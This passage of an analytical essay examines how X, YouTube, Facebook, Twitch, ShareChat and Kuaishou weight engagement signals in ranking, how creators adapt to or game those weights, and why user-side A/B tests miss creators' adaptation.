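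Advice to creators appeared on the day of the August release, when Malk told readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that sharing a link was worth 40 likes and that people who still optimised for likes were invisible. He also warned that one report could destroy a post, which confuses the weight on the predicted chance of a report with a penalty for each actual report. Two weeks later, Houghton (2026) advised musicians and marketers in *X Opens Algorithm* on native video, exchanges of replies and penalties for links.

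This shows that people tried to turn the weights into advice, but not that creators followed the advice or that it worked. No published study appears to have measured how posts changed after any of X's releases. X's later labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click suggest it considers such posts a problem, but creators were asking for replies long before August.

To look for an effect, researchers could count how often public posts on X asked readers to copy a link before and after 13 August, and compare the same creators' posts on another platform. A sudden increase on X alone would suggest that disclosure had changed behaviour, provided X had already been using the weights for some time. If X had changed the weights that same week, the effects of the disclosure and the change would be hard to separate.

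Publishing code can also let creators see rules before they take effect. Mick found an inactive rule for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It would cut a post's score by 70% if the post got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. A post with 80 reposts and 1,000 likes would be over that limit, but another 143 likes would bring it under. If X switches the rule on, creators will already know that they can avoid the penalty with extra likes.

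In December 2021, the New York Times published a simplified version of TikTok's ranking formula from a leaked company document. The formula added together predictions about likes, comments, playing time and whether someone would play the video, each multiplied by a value. The article didn't give the values, so creators could confirm which signals counted but not work out which was most worth faking.

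### The case for telling creators the rules

Secrecy can also harm honest creators. The newsletter The Wayfinder argues that rules which change without explanation keep people posting the way unpredictable rewards keep people gambling. It cites a survey in which 49% of newer creators and 74% of those with at least eight years' experience reported burnout. The survey didn't compare secret rules with public ones, and creators have other reasons to burn out, including unstable incomes. But the author's account of testing one video format after another shows how much work people can put into guessing the rules.

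Changes to a feed can also hurt people who aren't trying to game it. The Wayfinder describes a 2018 conference for government communicators, some of whom had seen their Facebook engagement fall to a fraction of its earlier level after the company began favouring posts from friends and family. A Facebook representative suggested that they start a group. They may have had urgent public information to share, but Facebook now rewarded a different format.

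Disclosing the weights gives small creators information that large firms can often work out for themselves. It also helps users. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to negative feedback, so people could learn that it was worth reporting what they didn't want to see. Disclosure also lets outside researchers check claims of political bias and look for flaws, as they have with the open code of Community Notes.

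The effect of disclosure on gaming depends on the rule. In the Kenya phone experiment, disclosure did less damage to weights that the researchers had chosen with gaming in mind. *Clickbait vs. Quality* suggests that disclosure could even raise content quality by making tricks easier. A rule that depends on secrecy is fragile, because creators can learn from results and employees can leak documents.

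A platform can publish some parts of its system and hide others. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X's August release included the ranking weights but not the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said that publishing those systems would help people evade them or create spam. This distinction is reasonable because honest creators can use ranking weights to decide what to make, while the exact workings of a spam detector mostly help people who want to get past it.

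X's new transparency tool could weaken that protection because it shows users which labels X has attached to their posts. A spammer could publish several versions of a message and see which wording avoids a label. X has limited the pilot to randomly chosen accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. Those limits make such testing harder, but someone who controls many eligible accounts may still get access through a few of them.

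## What platforms have tried and reported

Large platforms have changed what their rankings reward several times, often after creators learned to exploit the old metric. Outsiders know about the results mostly from company posts, leaked documents and papers by the platforms' engineers. These sources contain much more information about how users responded than about how creators did.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

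Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted many views. Creators could get views with a misleading title or a thumbnail of something that never appeared in the video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, says that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish.

YouTube switched to watch time. In an August 2012 post for creators, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it said it would suggest videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on YouTube, including time spent on whatever they watched next.

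When YouTube began using watch time in its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at the company. This could have happened because the old recommendations drew many clicks to videos that people soon abandoned, or because people simply started watching longer videos. Someone who watches for an hour a day and spends four minutes on each video watches 15 videos. At five minutes each, they watch 12, which is 20% fewer, whether or not the videos are better.

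Advertising rules, as well as ranking, gave creators a reason to make longer videos. For years, YouTube allowed advertisements in the middle of a video only if it lasted at least ten minutes, a limit it cut to eight in 2020. A video stretched to just over ten minutes may therefore have been a response to the advertising rule. Animators, who can need weeks to produce a few minutes of video, complained that ranking by watch time favoured formats such as recorded gameplay. Their complaint shows that a new metric can hurt creators who never exploited the old one.

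### Asking viewers what they thought

Watch time doesn't measure whether viewers found a video worthwhile, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos they had watched on a scale of one to five stars. Goodrow explains that only videos with four or five stars count towards what the company calls valued watch time. Because few people answer, a model predicts the ratings that everyone else would have given. YouTube keeps some answers out of the model's training data to check its predictions.

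Surveys of this kind are harder to fake than clicks because YouTube chooses whom to ask, so a creator with a thousand fake accounts can't make them all answer. But a model predicts most of the ratings from other information about the video and the viewer, so a creator might still raise them by imitating whatever the model associates with satisfied viewers. YouTube has published no estimate of how often this happens, or of how much satisfaction rose after it introduced the surveys.

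*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The ranker combines these predictions by weighted multiplication, and engineers tune the weights by hand.

Viewers can also tell YouTube what they don't want. Mozilla tested these controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022) with more than 20,000 volunteers who installed a browser extension. After a volunteer rejected a video, Mozilla measured how often YouTube recommended similar ones, compared with a control group whose rejections never reached YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints.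 Because the last two buttons have little effect, a creator who annoys some viewers may not lose much of those viewers' attention.

### Original Shorts

Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short (its short-video format) as soon as the video starts to play, with no minimum watch time. According to PPC Land's *YouTube creators report drops in Shorts viewership after September algorithm change*, this raised the reported counts but did not directly affect creators' earnings or their eligibility for YouTube's Partner Program. A platform can thus make a public count easier to inflate without making it more profitable to do so.

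A simple way to get views on Shorts is to repost a clip that has already done well for someone else. On 1 October 2026, YouTube announced that its recommendations would give more priority to original videos and reduce the reach of channels that mainly repost other people's work. The change follows YouTube's existing spam policy, in which YouTube tells creators to add something of their own, such as commentary, educational value or unique editing (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*).

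Search Engine Journal's *YouTube To Cut Reach Of Channels Reposting Barely Changed Clips* reports that Rene Ritchie, who speaks to creators on YouTube's behalf, gave examples of changes that don't count as original work: voice-overs that only describe what is on screen, minor technical edits, and bulk changes made from a template. If a channel moves to original work, the system will reconsider its reach. Ritchie didn't say when the policy starts, how long reconsideration takes, or where a channel can check its status. Engadget's *YouTube takes aim at clipper accounts, will prioritize original Shorts* adds that YouTube had not explained how the system would work or whether it would also affect creators who cut Shorts from their own longer videos.

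Meta's platforms have similar rules. In 2024, Instagram stopped recommending reels from accounts that mainly repost, and in April 2026 it extended the rule to photos and carousels. Search Engine Journal reports that an account can become eligible again when most of its posts over a rolling 30-day period are original. Facebook said in July 2025 that repeat offenders would temporarily lose access to its monetisation programmes and get less distribution for everything they post.

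These rules are based on where a video came from instead of how people react to it, so more watch time alone can't make a reposted clip eligible again. Creators can respond by doing the least that counts as original. If Instagram's rule works as described, an account with 60 reposts in a month could become eligible by adding 61 trivial posts of its own. Tools that generate video automatically make such posts easy to produce, and the announced rules don't set a quality standard for original work.

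YouTube has published no results, and creators have had only days to respond. Their responses will also be hard to trace to this change. In late 2025, analysts who examined data from channels of many sizes thought that YouTube had begun favouring newer Shorts, but Search Engine Journal noted that the company had not confirmed any change. When a platform changes its ranking without announcing it, researchers may not know which weeks to compare.

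### Facebook and the click

Facebook had a similar problem with clicks on news links. In an August 2014 post, *News Feed FYI: Click-baiting*, it said that publishers were withholding information from headlines to attract clicks, and that this pushed their posts up the feed. In a survey, people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

Facebook added two checks. If people clicked a link and came straight back, it took this as a sign that the article had disappointed them. It also compared clicks with likes, comments and shares, since an article that many people open but few discuss may not have been worth opening. Both checks can fail. For example, a disappointing article can pass the first check if the page is slow or if a slideshow reveals the answer on the last slide, because both keep people away from Facebook for longer.

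The survey measured people's stated preferences before the change, so it can't show whether clickbait fell afterwards. In 2016, Facebook said that people were still complaining about clickbait, and added a classifier that staff had trained on labelled headlines. In 2017, it began looking separately for headlines that withheld information and headlines that exaggerated. These revisions suggest that the first checks didn't solve the problem, but they don't show whether publishers had learned to pass the checks or the checks had missed many bad headlines from the start.

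Creators also asked for engagement outright, with posts such as "like if you love your sister". Facebook reported in April 2014 that people found posts that asked for likes 15% less relevant, on average, than other posts with similar numbers of likes, comments and shares, which is a direct estimate of how misleading those numbers had become. In December 2017, Facebook announced that it would demote posts that asked for votes, reactions, shares, tags or comments, and impose heavier penalties on pages that kept posting them. It exempted genuine requests, such as those for help finding a missing child. Facebook did not publish how much less common the demoted kinds of posts became.

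### Points for interaction

The following month, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading and viewing, which gave creators more reason to seek the same reactions. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but said the time they did spend would be more valuable.

Hagey and Horwitz later gave a fuller account in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), using documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. The documents showed that comments, likes and reshares had been declining during 2017, which worried the company. The new score, known internally as MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. Facebook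 then multiplied these points according to the relationship between the people involved.

Suppose a holiday photograph gets 200 likes and five significant comments, while a post attacking a rival party gets 40 likes, 40 angry reactions and 20 significant comments. Without the multipliers, the photograph earns 200 + 150 = 350 points. The attack earns 40 + 200 + 600 = 840 points from fewer than half as many interactions.

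MSI combined several signals, but creators could raise most of them at once by provoking people. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that political parties in Europe had told the company they did this after the switch to MSI. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. According to the report, parties that had become more negative worried about the long-term effect on democracy.

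Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official in 2018 to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. He said staff felt pressure to make bad content because their work would do poorly otherwise.

This is some of the most direct evidence that creators adapt to a multi-signal ranking on a live platform, but it is only testimony. The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, and the 80% is one team's estimate, not a count of its posts. The American candidates in Ramaswamy and Bailey's study didn't chase divisive topics, but a party can become more negative without changing its topics.

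Facebook disputed that the change was responsible for political division. Its spokesperson said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before social media platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some ways, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. His answer did not include an estimate of how much gaming occurs.

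### Five points for anger

The history of the weight on emoji reactions is better documented. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) describes it using the same leaked documents. From 2017, Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. It reduced this to four times in 2018 and made further cuts later. In September 2020, it set the weight on the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each.

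Angry reactions were rare. A 2020 document listed 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have made up less than 2% of all the points from those three reactions. But Facebook's data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, so even a small share of the total points can make a big difference to which of these posts reach the top.

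After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity on Facebook didn't fall. The Post's account doesn't give the size of these effects, and a short-term drop in such content wouldn't show whether creators had changed what they posted or the feed had stopped promoting the same kinds of posts.

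Removing one signal may also leave the tactic effective. In the example of the photograph and the attack, giving angry reactions no weight lowers the attack's score from 840 to 640, still well above the photograph's 350, because most of the attack's points come from comments. A Facebook spokesperson told the Post that the company was still working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

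Other changes conflicted with the company's own metrics. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) describes a model that predicted whether users would call a post "bad for the world". Demoting those posts strongly reduced how many of them people saw, but people also opened Facebook less often, and the company adopted a weaker version. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg resisted extending another change, which removed a boost for posts likely to be reshared, if doing so would substantially reduce MSI. Two years after introducing MSI as a better measure of value, Facebook was treating it as a target to be weighed against other measures of value.

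A March 2026 BBC documentary, *Inside the Rage Machine*, looks at this kind of pressure. Its page on BBC Select, the BBC's streaming service, presents division as part of the platforms' business model. Mint's *TikTok and Meta's algorithm race compromised safety for engagement, say whistleblowers* reports that a Meta engineer told the BBC he had instructions to let through more "borderline" content, meaning harmful but legal posts such as conspiracy theories, because the company's share price had fallen. MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying that they "sort of told us" this was the reason.

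Mint also reports that Matt Motyl, a senior Meta researcher, showed the BBC internal studies that found more bullying, hate speech and incitement on Instagram's Reels than elsewhere on the platform. Another former employee said that Meta assigned 700 staff to growing Reels while refusing safety teams two child-protection specialists. Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain and pointed to its investments in safety. TikTok said the claims about it were fabricated.

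The whistleblowers' reported claims mostly concern staffing, moderation and commercial pressure. If they are right, a platform may leave an exploitable signal in place because the resulting engagement is good for business. But none of the claims shows how creators responded to a single ranking change.

### Twitch adds follows, chat and spending

Engineers at several companies have published results from A/B tests of multi-objective ranking, which are more precise than these histories. In an A/B test, a platform gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one.

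*Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming*, by Gu, Tavares and colleagues, describes a system at Twitch, a site for live broadcasts of video games and other activities. The old ranker ordered channels by the predicted chance that a viewer would watch for a short time. The researchers wanted the ranking to also account for actions that suggest lasting interest, but these are rare. Viewers followed a channel about 90 times less often than they clicked on one, and chatted about 20 times less often.

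Many of these actions also come late, because someone may watch a streamer several times before following. The researchers therefore trained the new models on data that credited a recommendation with any chat, follow or payment in the next 14 days. This produced 12 times as many positive examples of chatting. A separate model still predicted short watches from fresh data, so that the ranker could respond to recent changes in taste. The final score is a weighted sum of the predictions for a short watch, a long watch, a chat message, a follow and a payment.

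Three 14-day tests each compared a new version with the one before it:

| Change tested | Daily active viewers | Long watches | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several signals instead of one | +0.09% | +0.16% | Revenue per frequent viewer +0.56% |
| Different weights for new and frequent viewers | +0.03% (not significant) | +0.07% (not significant) | Daily active viewers among new or occasional users +0.15% |
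| One shared model for four of the five signals | +0.08% | +0.10% | Follows +0.27% |

Only the first test compared multi-objective ranking with a single-objective ranker, and even that older ranker used some revenue information. A 0.09% rise means 900 more daily viewers per million. The effect is statistically clear and, at Twitch's size, worth having, but it is little evidence of whether viewers ended up with much better streams.

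The first test also shows why a platform can't rely on historical data alone. On that data, the multi-signal ranker was 2.07% better than a single-signal one at ranking channels viewers went on to spend money on, but 0.45% worse at ranking channels they watched for a long time. Yet long watches rose when the multi-signal ranker was tested on live users.

The second test gave new and occasional viewers a ranking based mainly on short watches, and gave frequent viewers one that balanced several signals. A streamer who wants to attract newcomers is therefore still ranked mainly on a single engagement metric.

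Some of the added signals look fairly easy to solicit. A streamer can ask viewers to type a word in the chat or follow the channel before a prize draw. The delayed window might discourage tricks that only get clicks, but it would count a solicited follow the same as a spontaneous one. Gu and colleagues report no measurements of such tactics and no outcomes for streamers.

### ShareChat learns its weights

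In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) tested whether ShareChat, an Indian social media company, could automatically learn better weights for its recommendations. The company already used a weighted sum of nine predicted behaviours, including likes, shares and views. Its staff had chosen weights that correlated with users coming back, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of tests.

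For three weeks, researchers randomly varied the ranking weights for 4.5 million users and recorded what those users did. To estimate how a new set of weights would perform, they counted users more heavily if their weights had been close to the new ones. To be cautious, they compared these estimates by the lower end of their margins of error and chose the weights that scored highest.

They cite Goodhart's law to explain this caution, but they are worried about estimates that look good by chance, not about gaming. A cautious estimate does not protect against creators who respond to the weights.

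Return visits were too noisy a goal. The margin of error on the offline estimate was so wide that it allowed for a rise of 300%. The researchers instead used a combination of metrics designed to detect the differences that mattered in past experiments. The learned weights then faced the old ones in two 14-day tests, on two short-video platforms:

| Outcome | First platform, 6.4 million users | Second platform, 10 million users |
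|---|---|---|
| Users returning the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Users with many positive interactions | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| The combined metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

These are 95% intervals, adjusted for the number of outcomes. The combined metric improved on both platforms, as intended. Return visits and time spent clearly improved only on the second platform, where each feed had its own weights. Both versions used many signals, so the tests compare two ways of setting weights and can't show whether several signals work better than one.

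Jeunen and colleagues also ran random weights in a real feed for three weeks. Each user had a different draw, so creators would still have faced roughly the average weights. The experiment therefore didn't test whether uncertainty about the weights discourages gaming, and the paper reports nothing about creators' behaviour.

### Kuaishou replaces its formula

The largest effects come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. Its old ranker multiplied together functions of the predicted signals, with parameters that engineers set by hand. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this formula with a neural network that compares about 500 candidate videos at once.

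Because no single behaviour records satisfaction, the network learns from comparisons. A video that a user liked and shared should rank above one the user only liked, which should rank above one with no positive response. The network also learns to match the ranking given by each predicted signal. During training, it puts more weight on any signal where it is doing worse than the previous version, so that improving on one signal doesn't make it worse on another.

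The researchers made one change that matters for gaming. They divided the predicted chance of a like, follow, comment or share by the predicted watch time, to get interactions per second. Suppose a user has 20 seconds and can choose between three videos:

| Predicted watch time | Chance of an interaction | Chance per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 10 seconds | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 5 seconds | 0.4 | 0.08 |

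The first video has the best chance of an interaction but uses all the available time. The other two take 15 seconds and give 1.1 expected interactions instead of 0.8.

Measuring likes per second makes padding less attractive. If a creator stretches a video so that viewers stay for 40 seconds instead of 30, and their chance of liking it remains 3%, likes per second fall by a quarter. Asking viewers for a like would still raise the score, and so might cutting a useful explanation short. He and colleagues introduced the measure to make offline and live results agree, and didn't test how creators would respond to it.

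In two of Kuaishou's main feeds, the new ranker raised time on the app by 1.39% and 1.20% compared with the old formula, and a seven-day retention measure by 0.20% and 0.13%. Comments, follows and shares rose in both feeds, while likes rose by 0.44% in one and fell by 0.27% in the other. The paper doesn't report how long the tests ran or their margins of error, so the small changes are hard to judge.

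Versions without some components did much worse. With fixed training weights, watch time rose by 1.69%, but comments fell by 7.4% and shares by 8.1%. Without the per-second measure, shares fell by 10.8% and follows by 7.9%, even though in offline tests that version agreed with the predicted chances of sharing and following much better than the old formula did. Both versions used many signals, so having several objectives doesn't guarantee progress on all of them.

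The old formula was already multi-objective, so this is another comparison between ways of combining signals. He and colleagues don't report outcomes for creators or any measure of gaming.

### Why a test on users misses creators' adaptation

Running these tests for longer wouldn't solve the problem, because creators don't belong to either group in a user-side test. A creator makes one version of a post, and the platform shows it to people in both groups.

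Suppose a trick increases a creator's audience by 10% under the old ranking and reduces it by 30% under the new one. If 1% of users have the new ranking, the trick still increases the total audience by 9.6%, so the creator keeps using it. The trick reduces the total audience only when more than 25% of users have the new ranking. A test on 1% of users would therefore give creators no reason to change, however long it ran.

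Platforms could get a comparison group by testing a new ranking on only half their users. But when creators stopped using a trick to game the metric, users of both rankings would see the improved posts, so comparing the two groups would miss most of the improvement.

The next table uses invented figures for the value users get. The columns show what creators have learned to make, and the rows show how the platform ranks it.

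| | Posts made for the old ranking | Posts made for the new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 100 | 97 |
| New ranking | 110 | 102 |

A test before launch compares 110 with 100 and shows a 10% gain. Once creators adapt to the new ranking, users get 102, so the lasting gain is 2%. If the new ranking had discouraged tricks or rewarded better work, the 102 could have been 120, and the same test would have understated the gain.

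A platform can learn a little more by keeping a small group of users on the old ranking after launch. Once creators have adapted, the new ranking scores 102 and the old one 97, a gain of about 5%. The fall from 10% to 5% would suggest that creators had reduced the gain by adapting, although users' habits or the season could also have changed. The platform still couldn't measure the true gain of 2%, because creators no longer make the posts they would have made if everyone had stayed on the old ranking.

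The choice of outcome is a separate problem, because a test that measured success by watch time would count the stretched opening of the tap-water video as an improvement. The outcomes reported for the tests at Twitch, ShareChat and Kuaishou are activity, return visits and spending, not viewers' considered opinions of what they saw. The same platforms train their rankers to predict closely related behaviour.

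To observe how creators adapt to a ranking change, a platform would need to randomly assign whole communities of creators to different rankings, then track their posts and what viewers think of those posts. Measuring gaming costs would require the same kind of randomisation. Facebook's 2018 change altered the incentives of nearly all its creators, but there was no comparison group.

### Measurements and claims

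In the table below, most of the measurements come from the companies themselves. Mozilla's test is the exception.

| Change | Measured effect | Company's claim | Evidence on creators' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time, 2012 | Views fell 20% at once | Viewers get more value | Complaints from animators; longer videos also suited the advertising rules |
| YouTube adds surveys and feedback buttons | Four controls prevented 11% to 43% of unwanted recommendations, in Mozilla's test | Well-rated watch time reflects satisfaction | None published |
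| YouTube favours original Shorts, 2026 | None yet | Viewers have a better experience and original creators a better chance | Too early to know |
| Facebook demotes clickbait and engagement bait, 2014–17 | People preferred informative headlines 80% of the time, in a survey before the change | Demotion improves the feed | None published, though Facebook kept revising its checks |
| Facebook introduces MSI, 2018 | No published measure of value to users | Time on Facebook becomes more valuable | Parties and a publisher reported pressure towards negative or divisive posts |
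| Facebook gives angry reactions no weight, 2020 | Less misinformation and graphic violence, with no fall in activity; sizes not reported | Facebook continues to reduce content that creates negative experiences | None published |
| Twitch adds signals to a single-objective ranker | Daily active viewers +0.09% in 14 days | The system balances several business objectives | Not measured by Gu and colleagues |
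| ShareChat learns its weights | Combined metric up on both platforms; return visits clearly up on one | Users have a better experience | Not measured by Jeunen and colleagues |
| Kuaishou replaces its formula | Time on the app +1.2% to +1.4%; likes up in one feed and down in the other | The ranker reflects satisfaction more fully | Not measured by He and colleagues |
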